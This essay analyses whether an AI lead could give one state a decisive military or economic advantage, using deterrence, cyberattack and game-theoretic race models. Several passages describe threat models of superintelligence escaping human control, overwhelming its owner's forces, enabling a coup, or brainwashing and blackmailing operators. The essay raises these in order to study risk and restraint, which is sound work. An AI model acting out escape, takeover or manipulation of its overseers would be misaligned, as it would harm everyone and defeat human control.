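Pimpale makes the most detailed case that deterrence could fail. He thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because of its cost. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so defence is ten times as expensive as attack. But if AI automated most of the leader's engineering, management and paperwork, and the rival's costs stayed the same, an interceptor might cost $100,000. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as radar satellites and underwater drones to find the rival's weapons. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

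A tenfold saving isn't enough in his own example, because it lowers the interceptor's price only to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Getting to $100,000 takes a hundredfold saving. His evidence leaves even the tenfold figure in doubt. At the two rocket companies he looks at, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending, overheads such as finance and legal work 21–22%, and the direct cost of what they sell 31–51%. If AI made all the research and overheads free, the companies would still spend a third to a half of what they spend now. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut direct costs, which include welding, materials and launch operations, by about 70 to 80%.

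Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive only because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. So the savings could be larger than the accounts suggest. A leader much richer than its rival could also win an arms race without the cheaper weapon.

The assumption that the rival's costs would stay the same is harder to accept. The satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and the United States doesn't plan to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation until 2028. If the rival got equally capable AI engineers a year after the leader, it would have their help for most of the construction period. Its task would also be easier, since decoys and trucks are simpler to build than a network of satellites covering the world's oceans.

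Pimpale's case is much stronger if the leader's AI pulls far ahead before anyone can respond. Rivals can see a satellite network, but not improvements in how the leader analyzes data it already collects. Winter-Levy concedes that rivals might not notice such a breakthrough and could be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. The leader might also have fewer scruples about attacking during that time. Cold War planners expected a first strike to kill tens of millions of people through fallout, whereas Pimpale estimates that very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the toll to tens of thousands. If both sides believed that the leader could win, it might not need to attack at all.

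### Weapons nobody has thought of

Sceptics can only examine weapons that someone has described, and a superintelligence might invent others. Fearon compares arguing about such weapons to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it. Racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

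He does suggest some limits on what AI can predict. It can't predict a private coin toss, so a general who uses one to choose an attack route keeps the route secret at least until the order goes out. It also can't predict exactly how a war will unfold, because too much depends on interactions that nobody can observe.

Pimpale offers another reason to study the known routes. An early superintelligence would probably first reach technologies that people already expect within 20 to 50 years, and only later anything truly strange. People can sometimes foresee technologies that far ahead. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one. A surprise is therefore less likely but still possible, and this is less reassuring if AI gets through those decades of research very quickly.

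*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an AI lead might be turned into dominance. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI systems can do about as much of this work as humans, the paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where research depends on long or expensive experiments.

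After a new weapon is designed, someone has to test it, build factories, produce it in quantity and train soldiers or robots to use it. The weapon then has to keep working once the enemy has seen it, and it has to prevent nuclear retaliation or make that retaliation harmless. Delaney mentions the idea of using miniature attack drones to set off small explosions that temporarily block missile launchers. He thinks this would probably not work on all the launchers and could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

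The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*) thinks the enemy's response would limit an AI leader's advantage even in a conventional war. He points to Ukraine, where both sides counter drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the leader can fight only as fast as its factories can replace what it loses. He adds that even a perfect strategist sometimes loses to an opponent who avoids being predictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a brilliant deception, but quicker French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army. The best plan available to an AI might be a similar gamble, and it might fail.

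These are good reasons to doubt easy victories over an advanced opponent, but they are less convincing if one side's technology is decades ahead. Weisiger himself notes that militaries unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent, and a rival far enough behind might be in that position.

### Attacking through computers

A cyberattack needs no missiles or factories, so it could come sooner than anything in orbit. To disarm a nuclear power, the attacker would have to find flaws in some of the world's best-protected networks, keep access to them undetected, disable enough of them at once, and follow up before the victim repaired them.

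The obvious defence is an air gap, which means keeping a system physically separate from outside networks. Weisiger says AI would have no reliable way around one. Fearon recommends much stricter air gaps for nuclear systems, though he has no solution for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the systems' operators. Command systems also have to send radio signals, which Fearon would protect with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, but nobody yet knows whether AI will help them more than it helps attackers.

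Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has strong reasons to try. But that record mostly reflects human hackers, so it is a poor guide to what better AI might achieve. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has already shown that AI can find software vulnerabilities. He still doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, and expects cyberattacks to confuse or delay the response instead.

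Fearon is most concerned about a lopsided advantage, in which one state can remove every intruder from its own networks while blinding the other's forces. That could make the first state's conventional operations much more effective, at least for a while. If both sides can penetrate each other's systems, the effect may be calming, because neither can be sure its own weapons will work.

### Outgrowing everyone else

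A state could also try to grow so rich that others had to obey it. This would work only if its AI raised output across the whole economy, other countries failed to copy it, and the state turned its wealth into control over them.

The last step, from an AI lead to dominance, is weakest against a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, a larger economy could pay for an army that a smaller one couldn't resist. Fearon says nuclear weapons change such contests from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, where the side that cares more can keep raising the risk of nuclear war until the other gives up. North Korea's economy is tiny, but nobody can safely invade it. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it give way on matters it cares about. The American economy is about 15 times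 as large as Russia's, and the United States faces similar limits in coercing Russia.

These ratios give some idea of how long the route would take. Suppose, for illustration, that two economies start out equal, and AI raises one country's growth to 30% a year while the other continues at 3%. The leader's economy would be 15 times as large after about twelve years and 1,000 times as large after about thirty. Even then, its advantage would only match those the United States has over Russia and North Korea, neither of which it controls.

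Faster growth would shorten the wait and help pay for the satellites and interceptors that might end the rival's ability to retaliate. Against a nuclear power, wealth matters mainly for what the leader can build with it. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally lacks the protection of nuclear retaliation and could lose its independence much sooner.

### How long the lead must last

Whether an AI lead could be turned into dominance depends mostly on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. If those states keep up, they counter each new weapon with a new defence, but if they fall behind, even a short lead may give the leader a chance to attack.

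A gap of a few months between two countries' AI models can be large in technical terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the effective computing power used to train the best models, a measure that counts both computing power and better algorithms, has been growing more than thirtyfold each year. On that trend, a developer six months behind has less than a fifth of the leader's effective computing power.

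In June 2026 Pimpale described AI assistance as fairly mature for software but much less mature in the other engineering fields that military hardware needs. A country could therefore lead in writing code without a comparable lead in building satellites. He expects the large cost savings by the mid-2030s, so a follower one year behind today would have most of a decade to catch up or prepare, unless the gap widened.

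Comparisons of public models also leave out how much computing power each side has. Delaney points out that China might steal America's best model and still be unable to compete, because it has fewer chips to run it on. He also expects developers to keep their strongest models private for longer, in which case public tests would miss part of the gap. Armed forces also have to test a system and change their doctrine and procedures before they can rely on it, and a government may not control the companies that make the models. The size of the gap on public tests therefore doesn't prove that two states are militarily close or that either can disarm the other.

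The strict definition of decisive advantage also requires the lead to last indefinitely. Under Pimpale's working definition, the holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A state that expected its rival to catch up within a year would have to cripple the rival's laboratories or forces within that year. The American atomic monopoly ended without such an attack. So the short leads that look most likely become decisive only if a government is willing to take an enormous risk very quickly, with weapons it has never tried.

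### What the probability estimates are worth

Delaney, whose estimate is above 50%, describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* how the leader could use its advantage to interfere with rivals' AI projects while building up its economy and then its military. He thinks chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so automated research could greatly improve the leader's AI.

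The reader who put the figure below 10% argued that almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably remove a rival's ability to retaliate, that defences against drone swarms are possible, and that it would be very hard for AI to surpass the best human hackers. The last reason looks weaker now that AI systems are finding software flaws themselves, but the other two don't depend on it.

Coates also concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely, in a manuscript that was still forthcoming when Patell and Guest cited it in February 2026. A state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at the same time. Patell and Guest do not give a number.

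Both percentages are personal judgements rather than results from a model, and there are no similar cases to base them on. They also assume that one country gets superintelligence alone. If the chance of that were one in five, Delaney's figure would mean an overall chance above 10%, and his reader's would mean one below 2%. The evidence on submarines, decoys and construction times fits the lower estimate better if the lead develops over several years. There is very little evidence either way about a lead that develops in weeks, and Delaney could well be right in that case.

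### Acting on a mistaken fear

Fear of a decisive advantage could cause a race or an attack even if such an advantage is impossible. Kreps and colleagues include this objection to Fearon's argument in their collection. One contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from the technology. Another, Miles Brundage, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

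Part of the argument about promises therefore still holds, because a rival can distrust a promise even if its fears are mistaken. But it does have to be afraid, and governments may not be. Delaney gives a probability of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. He also notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence.

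Considerable doubt about whether a rival could turn its lead into dominance might not prevent a war. How much doubt it takes depends on how bad an attack would be for the state that launches it. In the earlier example, fighting now was worth 0.3 to the declining state, and peace was worth 0.05 if its rival could later win easily and 0.4 if the rival could win only with heavy losses. If the state doesn't know which of the two it faces, it prefers to fight when it thinks the chance that its rival could win easily is above about 29%.

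If war instead destroyed 90% of everything, fighting would be worth only 0.05, and peace would be worth 0.9 as long as a later war remained just as destructive. Even if the rival's advantage would reduce the value of peace to 0.01, the declining state would fight only if it was about 96% sure that the advantage was coming. Doubt about whether the advantage is coming therefore does much more to prevent a nuclear war than to prevent a limited attack, and it may do very little to prevent sabotage that seems cheap and deniable. All of these payoffs are illustrative.

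Winter-Levy adds that governments know what a nuclear war looks like, whereas life after a rival has won an AI race is hard to picture and might not be so bad. That uncertainty should make them hesitate to attack. The leader has to hesitate too, because it can't be sure that a disarming strike would work. But its rival can't observe that hesitation or rule out a breakthrough it would never see, so it is hard for anyone to reassure the rival.

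A frightened government can also strengthen its own nuclear forces. More launchers, decoys and submarines would help whether or not the feared advantage was real, and would make that advantage harder to achieve. This is slower than a preventive attack but much less likely to end in immediate disaster. It still has risks. Winter-Levy points out that missile trucks have more accidents when they drive faster, and that a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior commanders decide when to launch.

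## Judge how much catastrophic risk the rivals share

A state that wins the race to superintelligence could then lose control of the system. If the system could defeat the world's armies, that state would be in as much danger as everyone else.

In Powell's model, one state gains whatever power the other loses, so China objects to an American superintelligence because the United States would control it. But if the system might escape control, China has reason to fear it even if it trusts the United States completely, and the United States has reason to fear it too. Both might then prefer that nobody build it, and they could agree to that without settling who will be stronger afterwards.

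Many people doubt that an international AI agreement could work because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A treaty can't last in that situation, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other was complying. A trust dilemma, or stag hunt, is easier to escape because each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Which dilemma two rivals face depends on whether each would still race if it knew that the other wouldn't.

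### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that it would not, and starts from the assumptions of people who favour racing. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both assumptions and draws these consequences:

1. A system that could overwhelm the great powers' forces could also overwhelm its owner's, so losing control of it would be ruinous.
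2. To put one state decisively ahead before others could catch up or interfere, AI would have to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail, with little time to invent new ones.
3. A race makes this worse by drawing resources away from research on control.
4. A state that wants to survive would therefore not build superintelligence if it believed that its rivals weren't building it.

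The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (The printed table matches the text only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

Step 1 is hard to dispute if the advantage comes from a single system that acts on its own. But Pimpale's satellites and cheap interceptors might come from many supervised engineering tools, none of which could take over a country. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this gradual route is unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and respond. So people who fear a sudden decisive advantage should also fear loss of control, and those who expect a slow build-up have less reason to fear either.

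Step 2 of the paper argues that fast progress makes loss of control more likely, but takes no position on how likely it is. The paper's summary then calls the probability high, which doesn't follow, because a tiny risk can grow tenfold and still be small. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would supply the missing premise, since it treats loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon. That view is at the pessimistic end of expert opinion, and Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

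Step 4 is the least secure. In the paper's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it wanted superintelligence only for protection from China, it would have no reason to accept the 10% risk without the Chinese project. A government that also wanted wealth, new medicines or supremacy might still accept the risk.

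The race becomes a trust dilemma partly because the paper assumes that states seek only security. If real governments always want a larger share, as those in Fearon's work do, the race is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma.

Winning the race could also harm the winning country even if its AI worked as intended. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that the few people controlling a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier. In the United States, a coup could destroy the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect. A leader who expected to be one of those few people might not see this as a harm.

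### A race with a 15% risk

The following example illustrates how bad a catastrophe must be before a state that wants to win will hold back. Its risk figure comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe, which is worth −C to both states. If C is 2, for example, catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it. A lone racer wins unless catastrophe strikes, two racers have equal chances of winning, and mutual restraint gives each state 0.5.

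| One state's payoff | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C |

In the bottom right entry, the two chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Each state wins in half of those cases, so each has a 0.36 chance of winning, and the remaining 0.28 is the chance of catastrophe.

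If the rival holds back, racing raises a state's expected winnings from 0.5 to 0.85 but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe. The gain of 0.35 exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe, 0.15C, when C is below about 2.33. In that range, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

If the rival races, a state that holds back will lose and still face the 15% risk from the rival's system. Joining the race gives it a 36% chance of winning without a catastrophe, but raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 28%. The risk doesn't fully double because in some cases both systems would cause a catastrophe. Joining is worthwhile if C is below about 2.83. Above that, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races.

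Between 2.33 and 2.83, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. This is the trust dilemma, and in the example it covers only a narrow range.

The range depends on whether a second project adds danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that it doesn't. In their model, the first state to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. A state that develops carefully while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. Once either state accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. A state gains by accelerating against a careful rival if

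**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.**

For example, if x = 0.1 and A − B = 1, a state gains by accelerating as long as c is below 0.4. If c stands for a 15% chance of catastrophe, the loss from the catastrophe must exceed about 2.67 before restraint can be stable, which is close to the lower threshold in the example. There is no upper threshold, because a mutual race is stable however terrible the catastrophe. A state whose rival is already accelerating bears the full loss anyway and only hurts its own chances by being careful.

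Which assumption is better depends on whether the loser could still finish a dangerous system of its own after someone else wins. The loser's project adds risk if it could, but not if the first superintelligence would prevent any others from being built.

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) adds that the lower threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state whose rival is holding back has nobody to lose to. Fear of Chinese supremacy can therefore explain why the United States would race if China were racing, but it can't explain breaking a treaty that China was keeping. That fear could, however, make the United States doubt that China was complying.

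### How a lead changes the calculation

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's success would be, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster.

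Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capability varies over the same range as safety. With an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety. More information makes the result worse. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 rises to about 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind risks losing its lead if it is careful. This is a problem for agreements that would open laboratories to inspection, although learning that a rival has stopped is different from learning that it is nearly as capable.

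When rivalry is most intense, this model treats losing as no better than disaster. Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be much worse than losing and give each state a choice between racing and pausing. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it. In their model, a winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

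The 15% is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as permanent loss of human control. They also cite an older survey with a 31% estimate for the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome, and say that median estimates for extinction are often around 5%. The 15% is not calculated from these figures. The respondents were also estimating how AI might turn out, whereas the model's input should be the risk that racing adds compared with pausing.

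The model has four possible outcomes:

- **Both states pause**, because the feared catastrophe outweighs anything they could gain by racing.
- **Both race**, which is most likely when they are almost level and a small burst of speed could decide the winner.
- **Either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable**, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do.
- **The leader pauses and the laggard races.**

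When two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas make racing dominant if C is below about 1.6 and pausing dominant if C is above about 8.9. The trust dilemma lies between these thresholds, a much wider range than in the earlier example. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less sure that racing would bring victory.

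A pause in this model is milder than a ban. A state that pauses still has a chance of building superintelligence first, and when both states pause, one of them wins the race safely. The result therefore supports an agreement to proceed slowly and carefully more directly than it supports the moratorium in the paper's subtitle.

An agreement to pause could fail because the weaker state prefers to race while the leader pauses, even if both agree on exactly how dangerous the race is. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 3. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. Even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.15, because it has less to lose than the leader. The leader still prefers to pause, since it has a lot to lose and would remain the favourite.

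### When leaders do not accept the estimate

A leader might think 15% is far too high. In the two-racer example, if each racer adds risk r, racing is dominant when C is below 1/(2r) − 1, and restraint is dominant when C is above 1/(2r) − 0.5.

| Risk added by each racer | Racing is dominant below | Restraint is dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | C = 49 | C = 49.5 |
| 5% | C = 9 | C = 9.5 |
| 15% | C = 2.33 | C = 2.83 |
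| 30% | C = 0.67 | C = 1.17 |

At a 1% risk of catastrophe, a leader has to see the gap between losing and catastrophe as about fifty times the gap between winning and losing. Someone thinking about human extinction might well see it that way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that catastrophe could plausibly be 99 times as bad as winning is good. But a commenter on the essay observed that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age, and a leader who believed that would put a very high value on winning.

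A state's trust in its own safety work causes more trouble. In the example, a state's choice depends only on the risk it adds itself, because holding back doesn't reduce its rival's risk. If the United States thinks its own project adds a 2% risk and China's adds 15%, racing is its dominant strategy until C reaches 24.

The problem is worse if the first superintelligence prevents any others from being built. Suppose a state expects a 5% risk of catastrophe from its own system and 15% from its rival's. If it stays out of the race, the rival wins and the risk is 15%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 10%. A state that fears catastrophe more therefore has more reason to race, and each government could sincerely believe that the other's system is more dangerous. The obvious objection is that racing would erode the caution that makes the state confident in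 its own system. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high both in an American national project to win the race and in today's lightly regulated competition.

Rivals who estimate the risk differently might not face the same kind of dilemma. If C is 5, a state that puts the risk at 15% should hold back whatever its rival does, while one that puts it at 5% should race regardless. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries perceive the risk the same way and stress that cooperation depends on a shared assessment. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work.

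Some leaders might also prefer ruin to subjection. C measures how much worse catastrophe is than losing, so it is zero for a leader who thinks them equally bad and negative for one who would choose ruin. A 15% risk gives such a leader no reason to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but leave them out of their model. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, according to *The Manhattan Trap*. A government that prefers subjection to ruin could still reject his view if it expected foreign domination to be certain and catastrophe to be unlikely.

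### What officials and experts have said

In the United States, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly acknowledge the risk of catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put it at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considers it probably not negligible. The essay argues that these views make cooperation with China possible in game-theoretic terms. A 10% risk is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, with both measured against the outcome of mutual restraint. But all four men run companies that are racing, so believing that the risk is substantial doesn't by itself produce restraint. They may expect others to race anyway, or trust their own companies to be more careful.

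Many Americans are worried too. The essay cites a Pew survey from February 2026, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to someday "destroy humanity". The essay's author found these figures with the help of an AI agent, so they are second-hand. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's seven authors.

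Evidence about American officials is weaker. Roussel and colleagues infer growing official concern from the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, summit declarations and new safety institutes, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 emphasised national leadership. Officials can believe in the danger and still give priority to staying ahead, and none of these documents includes the government's estimate of the risk.

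Growing alarm could also mean that people think catastrophe is more likely, not that they think losing control would be worse, as Roussel and colleagues assume. Either change would favour restraint, but their model cannot represent a change in likelihood because it fixes the probability of catastrophe at 15%.

China's leader has now publicly mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also praised AI as a new engine of growth and opposed stretching the concept of national security too far in AI.

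Specialists disagree about how much to read into this. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. She doubts that it shows concern about AI pursuing its own goals, which is what Western safety researchers usually mean by the term. Chinese policy has long demanded "controllable" technology, and the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic products. She does see a possible hint of that concern in his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

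Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a small but meaningful shift in China. She writes that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority while Chinese models lagged, and have become more attentive as those models approach the frontier. She leaves open whether this reflects conviction or a bid for international leadership, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves. If catching up does make a government more cautious, a laggard should be less tempted to gamble as it closes the gap. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the pressure to speed up is also greatest when the race is close.

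The public evidence shows that influential people in both countries recognise some risk of losing control of AI, but not that the two governments agree on how large that risk is or that either thinks it outweighs the danger of falling behind.

### Wanting restraint and relying on it

A state in a trust dilemma will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the two-racer example with a 15% risk, it must think the chance of this is at least 85% if C is 2.4, but only about 24% if C is 2.7. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, where mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual race, the figure is about 11%. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, which is right if the payoffs are that lopsided.

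The danger of a race may give a rival a reason to hold back, but a state can't infer from it whether the rival has a hidden data centre or privately thinks the risk is 1%. A government can also give speeches about loss of control while racing, in the hope that others will slow down.

The shared interest can also fade. If better safety methods cut the risk that each racer adds from 15% to 3%, racing becomes the dominant strategy for any C below about 15.7, up from 2.33. A race would then be much safer, but a treaty based on fear of the technology would be harder to keep. Once one state has superintelligence firmly under control, the danger of losing control no longer gives it a reason to treat its rivals well.

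As long as nobody knows how to control superintelligence, shared risk gives rivals a reason to agree not to build it, but each side still needs a way to check that the other has stopped. Barnett and Scher want governments to work now on ways to monitor and enforce a halt, before they decide whether to call one.

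## Judge what continued cooperation is worth to the leading state

A state that firmly controls superintelligence needs a reason other than fear of the technology to leave its rivals alone. Ordinary rivals often keep their promises because they will have to deal with each other again.

### How the next deal protects this one

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), asked how egoists could cooperate without a central authority. He invited experts in game theory to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament, although all the entrants knew the result of the first.

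Similarly, small units that faced each other for long periods on the western front in the First World War often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. One soldier wrote in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the enemy's ration wagons, but that the enemy would then stop his own rations. These men were not friends, and their restraint violated orders. Axelrod concludes that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the relationship will last.

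His payoffs can show how much the future has to matter. In each period, two states get 3 each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each state would respond to a breach by never cooperating again, which game theorists call a grim trigger strategy. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, while one that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good if

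3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to **δ ≥ 0.5**. A state that cares about the next period at least half as much as about this one has reason to keep the agreement, even if it would cheat a rival that couldn't respond.

Punishment doesn't have to be immediate. If δ is 0.9, the agreement would survive even if a cheat could collect 5 in each of six periods before its rival noticed. But the rival must be able to punish once it notices. According to Axelrod, any stable arms control agreement requires the victim to detect violations before they accumulate so much that its retaliation no longer deters. A breakout that brought decisive advantage in a few months would fail that condition, however patient both sides were.

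Cooperation also unravels if both players know which round is the last. Neither has any reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A lecture on repeated games from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that rational players of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds never cooperate. If Washington and Beijing both knew that the United States would become dominant in 2032, the same reasoning could undermine an agreement today.

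Cooperation suffers much less when the end date is unknown. Suppose each period brings a 10% chance that the relationship will end whatever the two states do. That reduces an effective discount factor of 0.9 to 0.81, still well above the 0.5 needed for cooperation. If the chance were 50%, the factor would fall to 0.45 and cooperation would fail. Nobody can currently say when a decisive advantage will arrive, or be sure that it will. If forecasts became more precise as the date approached, agreements would get harder to sustain just when they were most needed.

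Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals fight less when they expect to deal with each other again. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studies a two-stage bargaining game in which a rising power makes an offer and a declining power accepts it or fights. Between the stages, the rising power becomes more likely to win a fight. Players fought fewer preventive wars when this shift was smaller, when the rising power could commit itself, when the players could communicate, or when they interacted repeatedly. This evidence is much weaker for a state that expects never to need its rival's cooperation again than for rivals who expect to meet again.

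### What permanent dominance changes

If a state could break its promise and keep the gains forever, it would get 5 in every period instead of 3, so it would do better by breaking the promise at any discount factor. Patience, which protected the agreement before, now makes the breach more attractive, because a patient state puts more weight on lasting gains.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, saw the same problem in states that are safe because they are stronger than everyone else. Such a state would lose little if cooperation broke down, so others have "few hostages for its good behavior". He thought the best situation was one in which a state could survive being cheated but would still lose a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed. A state with a decisive advantage could survive being cheated, but it would not face that long-run loss.

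A real leader would seldom be certain of success, however. As an illustration, suppose that breaking the agreement leads to permanent dominance with probability q and otherwise to permanent punishment. The state gets 5 in the first period either way. After that it gets 5 a period if it has succeeded and 1 a period if it has failed. It does at least as well by cooperating if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [5q + 1(1 − q)],

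or, after simplifying,

**q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).**

At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation holds as long as the leading state's chance of success is no more than about 44%. Greater patience raises this threshold only slightly, since even a state that cared about the distant future as much as the present would break the agreement if its chance were above 50%.

The example assumes that the state gets one attempt, knows its odds and can never lose its dominance once it has won. It also assumes that the worst consequence of failure is losing the rival's cooperation, which is badly wrong for an attack on a nuclear power. If failure were worth −100 in every later period instead of 1, the state would do better to keep cooperating unless its chance of success exceeded about 98%. A cautious government might never be that confident, because it would be so hard to find every submarine and mobile launcher.

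But a government can choose when to act. If its chance of success is 20% today and it expects 99% in five years, it can keep the agreement now and break it later. Its rival then has to judge the agreement by how high that chance might eventually rise, and five years of compliance should do little to reassure it.

### Trading partners and other states

A state might also achieve dominance and find it worth less than it had hoped. The table below keeps the discount factor at 0.9 and the payoff from failure at 1, and varies only the value of successful dominance in each period after the first.

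| Value of dominance per period | Highest chance of success at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 2.5 | any |

If dominance is worth less than about 2.8 a period, the state does better by cooperating even if it is sure to win. The figure is slightly below 3 because the state still gets 5 from the breach at the start. For a state that is sure to win, the case for cooperating therefore depends on whether anything could make dominance worth that little even when no other state can resist.

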